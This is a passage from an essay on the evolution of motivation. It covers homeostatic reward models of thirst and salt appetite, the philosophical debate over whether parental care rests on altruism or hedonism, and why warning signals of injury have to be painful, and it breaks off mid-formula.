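The same drink goes from very rewarding to punishing, much like the sweet taste in Cabanac's research. The formula also puts different needs on one scale, so one need can affect the reward for meeting another. If the animal were also 10 units short of energy, the first drink would lower D from about 141 to about 106, so its reward would be about 35 instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases of this interference, such as hunger reducing interest in sex.

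The animal also has to value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose it can drink all the way back to its set point immediately, for a reward of 100. It could also first become 20 units short, for a reward of −300, and then drink back to its set point for a reward of 400. Without discounting, both plans are worth 100, though the second is much more dangerous. If the later reward is multiplied by 0.9, the second plan is worth only −300 + 360 = 60.

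For any path that ends at the set point, the total discounted reward equals

D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted D along the way

where γ is the discount factor. Getting the most reward is therefore the same as staying as close to balance as possible, with earlier deviations counting for more.

Because the animal learns from rewards, it can also prepare for a need that has not arisen yet. In one experiment, animals that regularly received alcohol after a cue learned to raise their body temperature at the cue, which counteracted the alcohol's cooling effect. When the cue came without alcohol, the animals became too warm. Hull's theory could not easily explain why an animal would move away from balance in advance, but in Keramati and Gutkin's model the early change avoids a larger deviation later.

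To explain the stomach-tube experiments, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how well a food will meet a bodily need. The estimate is zero for food the animal cannot taste and too high for saccharin. In an experiment they cite, thirsty birds learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount in their stomachs. When the birds stopped drinking depended only on the total amount of water they had received, whether in the mouth or the stomach.

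Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by giving very tasty food a bonus that does not depend on need. If each drink in the table were sweet enough to earn a bonus of 16, the third would give a reward of 16 and the fourth −16. The animal would take the third drink and stop there, 2 units above its set point.

Animals can also lose interest in one food but not in another that meets the same need. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for a salty starch solution and pull a chain for a sour one. After the rats had drunk as much as they wanted of one solution, they mostly performed the action that had earned the other. *Dopamine in the dorsal bed nucleus of stria terminalis signals Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2023) reports a similar effect in one brain region, where the dopamine response to a cue for food pellets fell after rats had eaten those pellets, but general fullness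 did not reduce it. A single set point for energy cannot explain these results, though the model could include other needs or a separate effect of boredom with a flavour.

### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013) suggests that an animal doesn't always have to try something in a state of need to learn how good it is, as incentive learning would suggest it does. According to Byrnes, the researchers used rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small metal stick came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to dislike the stick. One pressed itself against the opposite wall to get as far away as possible.

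The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that produce a severe need for salt. When the stick next appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, even though no salt water came. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, and all their experiences with the stick had been unpleasant.

If the rats had stored only how bad the stick had been, they should have stayed away. The learning rule from the first section stores a single value for each state, so it cannot explain this result on its own. The rats must also have remembered something about the salt that followed the stick.

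Keramati and Gutkin's formula shows how this could work. If a rat has enough sodium, a spray that supplies 4 units raises D from 0 to 16, so its reward is −16. If the rat is 10 units short, the same spray lowers D from 100 to 36, so its reward is 64. A rat that expects salt after the stick and can detect that its sodium is low could calculate the new reward without having experienced it.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) proposes that the brain adjusts a cue's value to the body's current state when the animal encounters the cue. For salt, the adjustment has to change the value from negative to positive, which multiplying the old value by a positive number cannot do.

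A hard-wired goal could also explain the result. The genes might make a rat want salt whenever its sodium is low, and the rat might approach the stick because it remembers that salt came next. Both explanations require an innate connection between low sodium and the taste of salt, and Dickinson and Balleine cite separate evidence for one. Rats normally reject a strong salt solution, but the first time they taste it after losing sodium, they react as they do to sugar.

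A recalculated reward explains the rats' behaviour slightly better than a plan to get salt does. Gnawing the stick had never produced salt, so the rats seem to have been responding to a cue that had become attractive. But they had no better way of getting salt. A rat that found a new route to salt the first time it needed any would be stronger evidence for a hard-wired goal.

Byrnes uses timing to explain why the salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour immediately but the sated rats kept pressing for food. The stick appeared only seconds before the salt, so the learning subsystem could predict the taste and the steering subsystem could respond to that prediction according to the body's need for salt. Pressing the lever was several steps away from eating, so the prediction of food was too weak when the rats decided to press. Timing would also explain why the sated rats did not open the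 flap.

Salt might also be a special case. A severe shortage can kill, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first. Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about the fear of snakes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing salt and food with the same delay and the same number of steps.

### Reward signals and conscious pleasure

More recent experiments have measured how dopamine neurons respond to salt as the need for it changes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that these neurons became less active than usual when rats tasted salt under normal conditions. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did, and the rats licked vigorously. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*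 (2023) models this change with a reward that depends on the distance from balance, as Keramati and Gutkin proposed.

These results make it more likely that the brain recalculates reward from the state of the body, but they don't rule out stored values. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024) argues that dopamine release in rats depends on both values stored from past experience and values calculated from the expected outcome.

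None of these measurements shows how much pleasure a rat feels. Dopamine activity and licking both increased when the rats needed salt, but a dopamine peak is not a good measure of pleasure, because the rats that had lost their dopamine still liked sugar. Facial reactions are probably a better measure, since drugs that weaken them in rats also lower people's ratings of pleasantness. But an animal could have those reactions without consciously feeling anything.

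### Where set points come from

Keramati and Gutkin's formula explains why water is rewarding to a thirsty animal, but not why the body has a particular ideal water level. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that such theories leave the origin of set points and the function D to evolution. Keramati and Gutkin agree that evolution determines both.

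The genes also have to supply a way to detect the gap between the body's state and the set point, and a way to recognise what will close it. Recognition is difficult because something can taste sweet, as saccharin does, without providing energy.

Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single number can represent all of an animal's needs, because some bodily limits are fatal to cross. Suppose foraging brings plenty of food but has a 2% daily risk of death, and an animal must keep its average daily risk at 1%. It should forage on half of its days. But if a single reward combined food and risk, either always foraging or never foraging would be at least as good as any mixture. The mathematics is correct, but a real animal gets hungrier when it stays at home, so a single reward that took hunger into account could also lead it to forage on only some days.

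Evidence from 2024 suggests that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward instead of all carrying the same signal. This is a problem for the idea that dopamine is one simple common currency, though the brain could still combine the signals when it makes a choice.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards that restore some bodily balance. It does not yet explain why animals enjoy novelty or company, for which nobody has identified a set point. It also cannot easily explain why a parent would go hungry to feed its young, since going hungry moves the parent's body further from balance.

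## Which is more reliable for parental care, love of the child or pleasure in its welfare

A parent that goes hungry to feed its young might want them to do well for their own sake. Or it might want only its own pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when the young thrive and bad when they suffer. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that natural selection is unlikely to have given human parents only the second motive, because they would then care for their children less reliably.

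Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an individual's own fitness and raises another's. Feeding one's own young usually isn't altruistic in this sense, because it helps spread the parent's genes. Psychological altruism is about motives, and means having someone else's well-being as a terminal goal. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), a reply to Sober and Wilson, the philosopher Stephen Stich thinks they were wise to choose parental care as their test case. Hardly anyone doubts that selection favours it, so the debate can focus on which motive produces it.

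### Three ways to build a parent

Sober and Wilson compare three designs. An altruistic parent does whatever she believes will most improve her child's welfare. A hedonistic parent does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain. A pluralistic parent has both goals.

Stich describes a parent who works out that a drink would most help her feverish child. An altruistic parent wants to do whatever helps her child most, so she fetches the drink. A hedonistic parent also wants to do what helps most, but only because of a further belief about her own feelings.

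Stich gives two versions of that belief. In future-pain hedonism, the parent believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't do what is most helpful. In current-pain hedonism, she already feels bad because her child is ill, and she believes helping will make the feeling stop. The second version is more complicated, because the parent must have the feeling, notice it and know what caused it.

Sober and Wilson judge the designs by availability, reliability and energy use. A mechanism has to exist in some ancestors before selection can spread it, it has to produce care when the child needs it, and it takes energy that the body could use for something else. They see no reason to think that altruism would have been less available than hedonism or needed more energy, so they choose between the two by reliability.

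They may settle the question of availability too quickly. Both designs face the problem of how genes can attach a desire or a feeling to a learned concept such as "my child". An infant's cry or smell could help train either connection. But animals probably felt distress long before any of them had a goal as abstract as another's welfare, which might have given hedonism a head start.

### Matching distress to the child's needs

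Two of Sober and Wilson's arguments concern the connection between believing that a child is in trouble and feeling bad about it. The first is that this connection is unlikely to be perfect. A hedonistic parent who knows that her child is ill but feels nothing has no reason to help, whereas an altruistic parent has a reason whether or not she feels bad.

Stich agrees that the connection will sometimes fail, but replies that natural selection has often relied on such connections. For example, the belief that danger is nearby triggers fear. Selection could in principle have left out fear and installed a terminal goal of taking protective action when in danger. Since it did not, Sober and Wilson need some special reason to think that it would leave out the feeling in parental care.

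This is a good reply to the claim that feelings are too unreliable, but it gives hedonism little support. Fear can make an animal run even if ending the fear isn't its goal. In the same way, a parent's distress might make her want her child to recover. She would then be an altruist whose goal depends on a feeling, so her care could fail in the same situations as a hedonist's.

The second argument is that the feelings must also be strong enough. Sober and Wilson write that the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a temple massage, and that this may take "some tricky engineering". Stich answers that fear needs the same engineering. A tiger on the path has to cause far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away, and natural selection produced that difference.

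Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out that altruists have this problem too. An altruistic parent has other terminal goals, and her concern for her child must usually be strong enough to outweigh them. Machery's point seems decisive. Like the bonus for eating in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, a motive to care for a child has to be the right strength, whether it is love of the child or pleasure in its welfare.

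Stich notes that neither argument applies to future-pain hedonism. A parent motivated this way acts on a prediction that she will feel bad, so she can help even if the child's illness causes her no distress now.

### Whether a second motive is worth its cost

Sober and Wilson's third argument favours the pluralistic parent over the purely hedonistic one. If love and the wish to avoid distress can each lead her to help her child, one motive can still work when the other fails. Sober and Wilson compare this to the backup systems in a space shuttle.

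Stich replies that backups have drawbacks, and that engineered and evolved systems often do without them. People have only one heart and one liver, and the loss of the shuttle Columbia showed that it lacked a backup for something crucial. Sober and Wilson do not show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

An invented example shows what they would have to establish. Suppose that the number of children a parent raises is proportional to the share of their serious needs she responds to, and that building and running a second motive lowers that number by some percentage. If each motive works 90% of the time and they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time, so a parent with both responds to 99% of needs instead of 90%. The second motive is worth having if building and running it lowers the number of children she raises by less than 1 − 0.90/0.99, or about 9%.

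| | Needs met with one motive | Needs met with both | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each motive works 90% of the time, independently | 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| Each motive works 99% of the time, independently | 99% | 99.99% | 1.0% |
| The parent notices 15 needs in 16, and each motive then works 96% of the time | 90% | 93.6% | 3.8% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because both motives begin with the belief that the child needs help. If a parent sleeps through the crying, neither her love nor her distress will get her out of bed. A backup motive also adds less when the first is already very reliable, as the second row shows.

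On the other hand, a parent's feelings about her young may take few extra resources, since animals already need pleasure and pain to deal with food and injury, and she could use much of the same machinery. Nobody knows how many resources each design really needs or how often it fails, so the argument does not favour any of them.

### When care brings no relief

Stich takes the fourth argument much more seriously. A hedonistic parent cares for her child because she believes that doing so will make her feel better. If she learns from experience that it doesn't, she should become less inclined to care for the child. Sober and Wilson conclude that her desire to help will last only if she is "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

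Stich makes the argument more precise. If the feverish child drinks but gets no better, and the parent still feels terrible, she can conclude that the drink was the wrong remedy. She has no reason yet to doubt that actually helping her child would make her feel better. But her care depends on that belief, and several things could undermine it. Her child might recover without her feeling any better, she might neglect her child and feel fine, or she might pick up a mistaken theory that parental guilt always fades within a day.

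The learning rule for the thirsty animal shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a parent expects relief worth 1 from helping and 0.3 from distracting herself, and her learning rate is 0.5. If helping brings no relief on two occasions, her estimate for helping falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25. She now prefers to distract herself, and because she has stopped helping, she won't find out if those two occasions were just bad luck.

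This problem is more serious than the imperfect connection in the first argument. A parent who feels distress on 95 out of 100 occasions when her child is in trouble will still look after it fairly well, but one who no longer believes that helping makes her feel better will, as Stich puts it, provide care only by accident. An altruistic parent's care doesn't depend on that belief. She may learn that a remedy doesn't work, but nothing she learns about her own feelings gives her a reason to stop looking for one that does.

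### A link that evidence cannot change

Stich nevertheless thinks a hedonistic parent could be just as reliable. The opposing argument assumes that the link between helping and feeling better is an ordinary belief, which almost any other belief can help to support or overturn. But the mind also seems to contain what Stich calls sub-doxastic states, which work like beliefs in reasoning but are much harder to revise, and which people usually cannot find by introspection.

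Stich's most familiar example is grammar. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state. A speaker can have a completely mistaken theory of those rules and still talk normally. Stich also cites the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who argue that children are born with core beliefs about objects and numbers. Many people later learn theories that contradict these beliefs, but the beliefs still affect how they perform in experiments.

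If "I will feel bad unless I do what is most helpful for my child" were a state of this kind, disappointing experiences would not remove it. The parent would always want to help her child as a means to pleasure and freedom from pain, the only things she wants for their own sake. Sober and Wilson's "unalterable illusion" would then be useful design. Stich claims only that the argument leaves open the possibility that parents are built this way, and so gives no evidence for altruism.

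The difference between a revisable belief and a fixed one is also a matter of degree. If the parent in the example had a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, she would keep helping until it had failed to bring relief 24 times in a row. Selection could therefore have gradually made a hedonistic parent more reliable by making her slower to learn that helping does not bring relief.

The main weakness of Stich's proposal is that nothing he cites is very similar to the link he needs, which is between one person's future feelings and what is best for a particular child. Grammar and beliefs about objects apply to far more situations. His examples show that the mind can protect some information from evidence, but they don't show that it protects information about this link.

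### What Schulz defends

In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, the philosopher Armin Schulz (2011) argues that Sober and Wilson's case is still compelling despite Stich's objections. He thinks some of the objections rest on a confusion and the others are too weak to support everything Stich concludes from them. He claims only that Stich has given no reason to deny that evolutionary theory has advanced the debate, not that the theory has proved that psychological altruism exists.

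Stich does conclude too much in at least one way, because an argument can be evidence for altruism without ruling out every kind of hedonism. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that we began by thinking altruism, hedonism with an ordinary belief and hedonism with a fixed link were equally likely. If the fourth argument then led us to think that selection was only a fifth as likely to produce hedonism with an ordinary belief as either of the others, the probability of altruism would rise from 33% to about 45%, while that of the two kinds of hedonism together would fall from 67% to about 55%.

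This is a modest gain, and it depends on having taken the ordinary-belief design seriously. Someone who already expected selection to protect any belief this important would hardly change her mind. But most people tempted by hedonism probably think that parents have learned what makes them feel good, and the fourth argument counts against that.

Altruism might also be simpler. A fixed link between helping and pleasure produces the same want as a terminal goal, but with an extra step of reasoning. Selection could have fixed the want itself instead of the link. Hedonism with a fixed link becomes more likely only if ancestors already did everything for pleasure, so that adding a link was easier than adding a goal. The experiments on rats and sugar solution suggest otherwise, because the rats seemed to act on stored values instead of expected pleasure.

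More generally, Piccinini and Schulz argue in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* that a desire to help others at least partly for those others' sake is adaptive if it is useful in generation after generation and so need not be learned. If it is better to learn when to help, they expect another kind of motive, which exists for the helper's sake but produces terminal desires to help others.

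Parental care fits the first condition well, since human infants have always died without it. Helping a neighbour is different, because it may be useful in one place and a waste of effort in another. This distinction resembles Rayo and Robson's argument that genes should supply a desire where ancestral experience is a better guide than an individual's own. It also suggests that Sober and Wilson are too optimistic in extending their argument from parental care to other kinds.

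### Batson's experiments on empathy

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question by experiment. He hypothesized that empathy, or feeling for a person in need, produces a terminal goal of helping that person. The main rival hypothesis was that people help because watching someone suffer is unpleasant. If so, they should help less when they can easily stop watching.

Batson and colleagues published an experiment in 1981 in which 44 female students watched another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape. Some participants had read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which the researchers expected to increase empathy. Others had read that she was very different. Half of each group would have to watch all ten rounds of shocks, while the rest could leave after two. When Elaine appeared to be coping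 badly, the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 2 of 11 offered (18%) | 7 of 11 offered (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 10 of 11 offered (91%) | 9 of 11 offered (82%) |

An easy way out greatly reduced helping when empathy was low, as we would expect of people who mainly wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable, but it made no real difference when empathy was high. The groups were small, but the contrast is large, and it is quite strong evidence that people high in empathy were not just trying to escape an unpleasant sight.

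Sober and Wilson accept this, but they think a hedonist can explain the result differently. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, recounts their suggestion that the participants may have wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. Leaving the room does not get rid of guilt, so even a selfish person might have volunteered.

Batson (2000), in *Unto Others: A service... and a Disservice*, complains that Sober and Wilson offer only explanations that experiments had already ruled out. His group had tested the guilt explanation in the 1980s by giving some participants a good excuse for not helping, such as the news that most other people had refused. People high in empathy still tended to help, so ordinary guilt is less likely to be their motive, though one could always propose a kind of guilt that no excuse relieves.

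Stich is also unconvinced that Batson has ruled out every alternative. But an explanation becomes less credible each time researchers must revise it after an experiment, even if it is never refuted. Batson's results make psychological altruism the better explanation of what his participants did. They don't show directly why parents care for their children, although it would be strange if people could want a stranger's welfare for its own sake but not their child's.

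### Whether the argument undermines itself

Sober and Wilson hold both that experiments cannot refute hedonism and that evolutionary theory makes it unlikely. Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, argues that these claims are in tension. To show that a hedonistic explanation will be available whatever the experiments find, Sober and Wilson would need a general method for turning any account of motivation into a hedonistic one. But that method would also turn their altruistic parent into a hedonistic parent who was just as reliable.

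Brunero describes a parent who follows the same instruction as the altruist, to do whatever she believes is best for her child, but who has this desire only because it brings her good feelings and spares her guilt. Selection acts on what parents do, so it could not favor the altruist for being more reliable. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two parents would behave differently, psychologists could in principle look for the difference. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that Batson's case and the reliability argument rely on the same everyday assumptions about how desires lead to action, so it makes no sense to accept one and reject the other.

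Sober and Wilson can avoid this problem by weakening their first claim to say that experiments so far have not refuted hedonism, rather than that none could. Evolution might then provide evidence that is hard to get in a laboratory. If altruistic parents responded to 99% of their children's needs and hedonistic parents to 98%, an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but selection could act on it over hundreds of generations.

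Sober and Wilson would still need a psychological reason to expect that difference. Their fourth argument works only if hedonistic parents reason from revisable beliefs about what makes them feel good. Evolutionary theory can explain why unreliable parents would leave fewer descendants, but it can't show that hedonists reason this way. Harman's objection therefore defeats the claim that evolutionary theory can succeed where psychology must fail, but it doesn't rule out using the two together.

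### Learning to want another's welfare

Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, grants for the sake of argument that Batson's participants were altruists, but notes that they were all American and nearly all college students. People from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies often give unusual results in psychological experiments, so altruism might be common in some cultures and rare in others, like skill at throwing an American football.

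Stich suggests how a culture could produce a terminal goal. A girl called Emma obeys her community's moral rules because she thinks God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer believes in any punishment, but she still wants to obey some of the rules, so her instrumental goal has become a terminal one. Stich also describes Chandra Sripada's theory that natural selection gave people a mechanism for picking up local norms and wanting to follow them for their own sake. If the norms tell people to help others, they will acquire terminal goals of helping. Biology would explain the mechanism but not the goals themselves, which only local history and culture would explain.

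Stich allows that different kinds of altruism could have different origins, and that a desire for the welfare of one's own children may be hard-wired. That seems the best way to combine his proposal with Sober and Wilson's argument. A community could last a long time without a norm of helping strangers, but not if its members had no lasting motive to feed their babies.

Emma's case is also a problem for the fourth argument, which assumes that a parent will stop wanting to help once she no longer believes that helping makes her feel better. Stich thinks this would always happen only if the mind kept track of which belief had led to each desire and deleted the desire when the belief changed. A parent might begin by soothing her baby to relieve her own distress, find out months later that it no longer does, and continue because she has come to want the baby to be well. Her care would then be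 reliable enough, but only because her motive had changed from hedonistic to altruistic.

### Whether a protected want is a terminal goal

Stich's defence of hedonism depends on calling the parent's protected desire to help her child instrumental. He says she has this desire only because she "thinks" helping will serve her own pleasure. But she cannot inspect this thought, and no evidence can change it.

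Brunero distinguishes two ways a desire can be connected to something else. Alice wants her father to be healthy because his health will make her mother happy. If she stopped believing that, she would lose her reason to want it. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and the desire itself gives him a warm feeling, whether or not he believes it does.

Sober and Wilson compare people who help for the sake of good feelings to a heroin addict who helps others only to get heroin. Brunero replies that the addict is like Alice, because he acts on a belief about what helping will get him, whereas most people who feel good about helping are like Barry. The warm feeling may explain why Barry has his desire, but it doesn't follow that he wants his father's health only as a means. This seems right, so a hedonist has to show more than that caring for a child feels good.

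A parent with Stich's fixed link falls between Alice and Barry. Something in her mind functions like a belief about her own feelings, but she could not state it or give it up. Whether her want differs in practice from a terminal goal depends on what the link represents, and Stich's two versions of hedonism have different consequences here.

In current-pain hedonism, the parent sees helping as one way to stop feeling bad. Even if no evidence can break that link, she may find an easier way. If she had a drug that removed her distress, she could take it and leave her child crying. Our ancestors had few such drugs, but they could distract themselves, or leave the child with someone unsuitable and try not to think about it. An altruistic parent could be tempted to do the same, but her relief would not give her what she wanted for the child. This is a better reliability argument than the ones Sober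 and Wilson give, because it works even if the link is immune to evidence. Batson's participants also had an easier way to relieve their distress than helping, and those high in empathy mostly didn't take it.

In future-pain hedonism, the link represents any failure to help as leading to pain, so it leaves no easier way for the parent to avoid that pain. She may know that the drug would stop her feeling bad, but the link implies that she will feel bad anyway. Stich's model does not settle whether her knowledge or the link would prevail. If the link always prevailed, her behaviour would differ from an altruist's mainly if she stopped caring about her own pain. She would then have no reason to help her child, while an altruist would still have one. Few of our ancestors can have been in that situation, so selection would have had little opportunity to favour one design over the other. For predicting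 what such a parent will do, we might as well call her child's welfare a terminal goal.

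## Pain and why a warning signal has to hurt

An animal could look after its body much as an altruistic parent looks after a child, wanting to stay uninjured as an end in itself and treating any sign of damage as useful information. People and probably many other animals also feel pain, which is unpleasant, hard to ignore and sometimes useless.

### Three ways to protect a body

When an animal steps on a hot stone, its fastest protection is a withdrawal reflex, a fixed response in which nerves that detect harmful heat make the leg pull back. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of consciousness* that a person's hand jerks away from a hot stove before the burning feeling arrives, so the feeling cannot cause the jerk. But a reflex is over in a moment, so it won't make the animal rest the burnt foot for a week or avoid hot stones tomorrow.

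A hard-wired goal of staying uninjured could protect an animal without pain. The brain would receive neutral reports of damage, like readings on a gauge, and the animal would work out what to do about them. This would work only if the animal understood what each report meant for its future, and if the goal were strong enough to outweigh whatever else it wanted.

A burnt foot hurts whenever an animal puts weight on it, so the animal has a reason to rest the foot even if it doesn't know that skin needs time to heal. Pain can also act as a negative reward, which lowers the learned value of walking on hot stones. Biologists distinguish these functions from nociception, the mere detection of damage. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* separates nociception from nociceptive sensitization, which motivates an animal to avoid or limit further harm.

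### Life without pain

Dearborn (1932) described a man with a good memory who could recall no pain except headache. When he was seven, he ran behind a labourer swinging a pick, and its dull edge caught him under the cheekbone and lifted him two feet into the air. He was in shock for a while but felt no pain, either from the blow or when a doctor poured iodine into the wound. *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a book chapter, describes Paul, a young man who cannot feel pain. He thinks he has broken bones hundreds of times, including his skull, and his hands are slightly misshapen.

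Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes some milder cases. Members of the Marsili family, who have a mutation that makes their pain very brief, have many scars and broken bones but avoid the worst injuries. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with two unusual mutations, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework. As a child she broke her arm roller-skating and did not seek treatment until the bone had set at an odd angle. Gwern adds that she is forgetful and that foster children stole her savings, but this is poor evidence about pain because mutations like hers seem to affect memory and anxiety too.

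*A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, 2021) cites a review by Randolph Nesse and Jay Schulkin, who conclude that people with reduced sensitivity to pain are very unlikely to live long. We can't judge how unlikely from individual stories, because adults who give interviews have survived, and people who injure themselves only slightly may never come to a doctor's attention.

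Someone who gets no signal from a broken ankle will walk on it, however much she wants to stay uninjured. Even perfect statistics on cases like hers would be evidence only that the body needs a damage signal, not that the signal has to hurt. To test whether it does, someone would have to give her the information without the pain.

### Paul Brand's artificial warnings

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to do roughly this. He treated people with leprosy in India and later in Louisiana. The disease destroys nerves, and patients then damage their hands and feet without noticing. Many people believed leprosy made flesh rot, a myth that Hektoen International (2017) credits Brand's work with dispelling.

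Brand and his colleagues developed gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger. They tried sounds and lights, then electric shocks. According to Gwern, patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits. When the devices gave shocks, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again. The project failed after years of research.

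On this account, a warning has to be unpleasant and impossible for the person to turn off. The patients presumably knew what the signals meant and wanted to keep their fingers, but they put whatever they were doing at the time first.

The story comes from Brand's recollections in Brand and Yancey's *Pain* (1993), a memoir published more than twenty years after the work began and later reprinted as *The Gift of Pain*. There is little reason to doubt the devices existed, since engineers in that period built sensors that turned the pressure on a numb finger into another stimulus. The evidence about the patients is much weaker. Gwern's summary does not give the number of patients, how often they ignored a warning, or whether they injured themselves less than patients without devices. It is reasonable to believe Brand saw what he described, but his observations are not a controlled experiment.

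The devices could also have failed for other reasons. They may have been uncomfortable or given too many false alarms, and the patients had already learned to live with numb hands. Someone who had worn a reliable sensor since birth might respond to its signals differently. Engineers have kept trying. Mining Weekly's *Smart glove helps leprosy patients* reported in 2014 that a hospital in New Delhi was testing a pressure-sensing glove partly developed at the University of Cape Town. A trial comparing new wounds in patients with and without such a glove would be much better evidence than the memoir.

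### Pain that people do not mind

People with pain asymbolia say that they are in pain, and can often say where, but they don't mind it. Moncoucy and colleagues report that these patients show no distress, don't ask for a painful stimulus to stop, and don't protect themselves as people usually would, even when the stimulus could cause lasting damage. The condition typically follows damage to connections between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, two brain regions involved in making pain unpleasant. To treat severe chronic pain, surgeons have produced a similar state by removing part of the cingulate cortex.

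Morphine can have a similar effect. Gwern quotes a 1978 account in which patients who received it when already in pain often said the pain was as intense as ever but no longer bothered them. Patients who received it before the pain began said they felt no pain.

The unpleasantness of pain can also occur without the usual sensation. Ploner and colleagues (1999) studied a man whose stroke had damaged the part of the brain that registers touch and temperature on one side of his body. When they applied enough heat to a spot on the affected arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm. But he could not say where the spot was, and he rejected descriptions such as "burning" and "slight pain".

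The brain therefore seems to process information about damage and the unpleasantness of pain partly separately. This makes asymbolia a better test than congenital insensitivity of whether a warning signal has to hurt, because patients with asymbolia still get the information. They presumably also still think injury is bad for them, yet they do little to prevent it. This is fairly strong evidence that in humans, information about damage is not enough to motivate self-protection if it isn't unpleasant.

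Brain injuries that remove the unpleasantness of pain are limited evidence about what could have evolved, because they may also weaken other responses to danger. In addition, in a species that already had pain, there was little selection pressure to make the goal of staying uninjured strong enough to protect it without pain.

### A cost that planning cannot cancel

Gwern starts his explanation of why pain hurts with how little information any one life provides to natural selection. He compares selection to running a business in which the only feedback, after millions of decisions, is whether the company goes bankrupt. Learning and planning are much faster, but they can go badly wrong because a planner judges actions by its own estimates. Gwern describes evolution as a slow outer process that selects on results and so constrains the fast inner one. He thinks pain similarly constrains an animal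 within its lifetime, by tying its plans to the actual condition of its skin, muscles and joints.

Gwern uses a creature imagined by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella to show why the check must be beyond the planner's control. The creature's feelings always agree with its plans. If it has to cross burning sand to reach water, running across it feels good, because that is the right thing to do. Gwern asks what would happen if there were no water.

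We can answer this with the learning rule for the thirsty animal. Suppose a creature with a learning rate of 0.5 expects a trip across the sand to be worth 9, but the water is gone and each trip leads to nothing else of value. The numbers are invented.

| | Burns feel like −4 | Burns feel like nothing | The trip feels as good as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the start | 9 | 9 | 9 |
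| After one trip | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| After two trips | −0.75 | 2.25 | 9 |

If staying put is worth 0, the creature that feels pain stops after two trips. The one without pain becomes less enthusiastic but keeps going, and its feet get worse. Morsella's creature never learns anything, because the reward it feels always equals the reward it expected.

People can override pain when a plan matters more to them. They put up with vaccinations, and some have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. The pain still counts against the plan, though, and will gradually change it if the expected benefit doesn't arrive. How much freedom people have also depends on the danger. Gwern notes that we can starve ourselves to death but can't die by refusing to breathe. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels' view that an urge should be hardest to resist where individuals rarely have good reasons to resist it.

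Pain can be out of proportion to damage. Soldiers may hardly notice a wound during combat, and chronic pain can continue when there is nothing left to protect. Kolodny and colleagues cite a review which found that animals have used cannabis-like chemicals in the body to adjust their responses to harmful stimuli for over half a billion years, or evolved this ability more than once. The brain can therefore turn pain down, but this is compatible with Gwern's argument, which depends only on deliberate planning being unable to do so at will. A circuit that suppresses pain during a fight evolved because it helped many ancestors, while one animal's plan to ignore a broken leg may be a mistake.

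It is less clear that the check must be negative. Suppose an agent lives for exactly 100 steps, and we add 10 to the reward for every step. The total for every plan rises by 1,000, so the best plan stays the same, even if no reward is now below zero. The sign can affect exploration, as it did for the simulated agents that started with values near zero, but a minus sign cannot be what makes pain unpleasant. The animal needs injury to be much worse than the alternatives. Rewarding an animal for escaping injury would be a bad substitute, according to a 2014 essay that Gwern quotes, because the animal might seek out danger to enjoy the return to safety.

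### Why most alarms are false

Pain often seems out of proportion to the threat. Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, explains this with the smoke-detector principle. A false alarm is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill, so a good smoke detector will sometimes go off when someone burns the toast.

Let a response cost C, let it prevent a harm of size H, and let p be the chance that the harm would otherwise occur. Responding pays on average when

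p × H > C

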